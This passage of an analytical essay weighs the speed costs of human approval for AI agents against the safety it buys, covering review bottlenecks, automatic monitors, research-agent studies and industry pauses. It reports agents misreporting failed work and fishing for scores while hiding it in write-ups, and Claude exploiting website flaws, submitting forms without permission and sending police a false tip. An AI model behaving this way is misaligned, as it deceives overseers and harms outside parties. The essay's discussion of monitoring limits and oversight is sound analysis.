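In the third row, robots speed up the rest of the work, so people become the slowest part of it. Requiring their approval then holds the work back more, even though the approval process hasn't changed. Genewein and colleagues expect the same to happen across the economy, as tasks that still need humans become bottlenecks and come under more pressure to be automated.

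The last row shows how to avoid most of the drawbacks of restricting action. A reviewer can approve a whole class of experiments at once, such as any change to a particular program on a sealed machine for a week. The agent can then choose each experiment based on the results of the previous one. This is reasonable when the reviewer can be sure that no experiment in the class will do serious harm.

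Sending only the risky cases to a person can still slow an agent considerably. If one software experiment in 100 needs a two-day approval and the agent does nothing while it waits, approvals add an average of about 29 minutes per experiment. Removing them would make the agent nearly four times as fast. An agent that could work on other projects while it waited would lose less time.

Reviewers' time is limited too. A machine that runs ten-minute experiments around the clock produces 144 proposals a day, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each can review 48 in an eight-hour day. A company with 1,000 such machines would need 3,000 reviewers.

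Anthropic ran into this problem when people had to review the environments it trains its models in. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to decide every case the automatic checks flagged. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. In April the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. This suggests that human review can become both slow and unreliable, because a backlog leaves reviewers less time for each case.

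Restricting an AI's actions adds little delay to work on patients, animals, cells and heavy equipment, because these experiments are slow anyway. They also include many of the experiments that can do permanent harm. Requiring approval for each step would greatly slow software work, but the AI can often work without it on a sealed computer, where a failed experiment harms nobody.

The difficult cases are fast tasks with effects outside the computer, such as trading, sending messages and defending networks against attack. Companies increasingly rely on automatic monitors for these. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI introduced tools meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the system if nobody resolves the alert in that time (Fortune, 2026). An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in 30 minutes, so this works only if most harm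 is slow or reversible. Anthropic's monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, which is safer, but it has to detect the danger from the action alone.

AI research is difficult for another reason. An experiment in training a model can be quick and can stay on a sealed computer, but it produces a more capable model, which is no longer contained if the company releases it. People can test the model first, although, as METR's review of Anthropic's case showed, such tests may not settle whether it is safe.

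### Gwern's economic argument

Gwern expects users to prefer agents even if tools are just as intelligent. Part of the argument is the arithmetic above, known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a person who oversees a trading program accounts for half of the delay in its decisions, improving the program can at most double the overall speed. Gwern writes that this is a crippling disadvantage in trading. As the program improves, a firm gains more by removing the person, and may do so even if the replacement is worse in other respects.

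People can also make the results worse. Gwern's best example is advanced chess, in which players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. A supervisor who rarely makes decisions also loses the skill to make them, like a driver who always follows a navigation system.

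Finally, Gwern points out that most customers want an outcome. A person who asks for directions wants to reach the destination, and would prefer not to drive. Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure for it to remain.

The argument is strong where speed earns money and a score captures everything that matters. Winning is all that matters in chess, so a player who overrules a better program only loses more games. In a drug trial, the person who refuses an experiment is often preventing a harm that the company's score leaves out, such as damage to a volunteer's liver. Her refusals would look like errors if the score measured only how quickly the company developed drugs.

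Competitive pressure to drop approval is also much weaker for slow work. A rival that dropped the two-day approval would finish its liver tests 20% sooner, but it would still have to run the same trials before regulators let it sell the drug, and a single accident could cost it more than it saved. In software, a firm may be unable to compete with a rival 289 times as fast, but it can let its agent act without approval on a sealed computer and lose very little speed. Competing firms are therefore likely to give up approval much sooner than sealing. They will also be under pressure to give up sealing where a system needs the live internet to be useful, as most office assistants do.

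Knight Capital's losses are evidence both for and against letting automated systems act with little human involvement. Gwern cites them to explain why trading firms can't put many people in the loop, and why people then struggle to step in when something goes wrong. Leaving people out made the firm faster, but within months it had to sell itself to a competitor.

### What research agents have achieved

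AI research is a good test of how much an agent gains from freedom, because an agent can do nearly all of the work on computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data.

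The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using language models, further credit for specialised chips, its own computer and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature well, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial data sets, gave them up too soon and presented the failures as findings. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

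The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and needed human help with only one technical fault. The researchers also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the submissions. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all of the same failures.

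Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked the narrower question of whether an agent could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, in a sealed environment without internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

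Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and when the researchers compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Fable's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable described this in its working notes as fishing for better results, but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention it.

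Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training came closer but still fell short. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. So these agents had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

Agents do best when a program can score every attempt. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. They started from a method that needs 3,290 steps and knew only that a better one existed. The latest record claimed on the public leaderboard was 2,600. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents beat the human baseline. This kind of search depends on many quick attempts, so a two-day wait before each one would have made it impossible.

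Outside such tests, people already give agents a lot of work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026, the agents' total was still below the people's. If a person needs an hour to check a day of an agent's work, checking 3.1 agent-workdays takes more than a third of an eight-hour day, and checking eight would take all of it.

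### What autonomy itself contributed

None of these studies measures the effect of autonomy directly. To do that, researchers would have to give the same model the same budget twice, once to work alone and once with a person approving or choosing each experiment. Still, the details of the studies suggest what the effect is.

Autonomy clearly added labour and speed. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study ran hundreds of experiments in six days. If each round had first needed a two-day approval, they could have completed fewer than three. They also repaired their machines without waiting for an engineer.

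There is less evidence that more freedom would have led to better ideas. Both agents finished with over half of their language-model credit unspent. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also finds that computing power is not the bottleneck. One agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The researchers had tried to prevent this by barring agents from starting to write their papers in the first 48 hours, but they let a second AI agent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

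At that point, an experienced researcher might have sent the agent back to work. A prompt answer would have mattered, because a two-day wait would have used up a third of the project's time. But a few well-timed human decisions might have improved the research while leaving the agent free to run its experiments, a benefit that a company will miss if it sees approval only as a delay.

Misleading write-ups also reduce the gain from autonomy. If people have to check everything an agent reports, letting it run experiments without prior approval moves some of their work to the end. Checking may take longer at that point, because the reviewer has to reconstruct hundreds of decisions.

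In laboratories, much of the gain has come from choosing better experiments, which a technician can carry out. Robin's suggestions were useful even though people did all the tests. Testing the 36,000 protein mixtures did require robots, but the model chose them in only six rounds. Taking two days to approve each round would have added 12 days, so a company could have kept a person in charge of that project without much delay.

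### How far to go

Some researchers want a firm limit on AI autonomy. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as they hand over more control. Their scale of autonomy runs from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code without human constraint. They saw no clear benefit in the last level that would justify its potential harm. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

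The example is a good reason to keep people in charge of rare, irreversible decisions. The scale is less helpful, because it ranks systems by what they decide, not by what they can affect. An agent that writes and runs its own code on a sealed computer would be near the top, while one that asks permission before dosing each volunteer would be lower, though it could do more harm. Coding agents that write and run programs are also now in everyday use, so a ban at that level would mean withdrawing them.

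In *Risks of AI scientists* (2025), Xiangru Tang and colleagues argue that developers of agents that do science should put safeguards ahead of autonomy. They propose three kinds of protection: training and oversight for the agents' users, better alignment of the agents, and control over the agents' tools and working environment. This approach leaves room for more autonomy as the safeguards improve. It also means more restraint in a chemistry laboratory than in a mathematics program, which fits well with the burdens of requiring approval. The hard part is deciding when a safeguard is good enough, especially if a company that wants to move faster makes the decision.

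Others think that competition will defeat any such restraint. Gwern calls reliance on tools a highly unstable equilibrium, because users of agents will outcompete everyone else. The record of 2026 is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases and paused some training, "but neither is stopping". Both had made real sacrifices despite competition. Starting in April, before the summer's incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. But it paused its riskier training environments and its cybersecurity tests only after those incidents. It also called for a verifiable mechanism to coordinate the pace of the whole industry, which suggests that it doubts how far one company can go alone.

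Anthropic made a similar choice in October, when it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A review that began in July had found Claude exploiting software flaws on other organisations' websites, submitting forms without permission and getting around restrictions on data. In many of the cases, people had given Claude an ambiguous or impossible task. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, but Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the company had already disconnected some of its riskiest cybersecurity tests, and it extended the measure to the rest of its evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring stop such behaviour.

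In the best-known case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to the police. Nobody had told the model to deceive them, but the assignment let it take almost any action and had no reviewer.

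The suspension makes testing less realistic, because customers use Claude on the live internet and a test on a sealed copy of a few websites can miss what the model would do there. A milder rule that let the model read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the false tip and kept most of the realism. It would not have been enough to protect against the software flaws, because even a request to read a page can carry a hidden command to the server.
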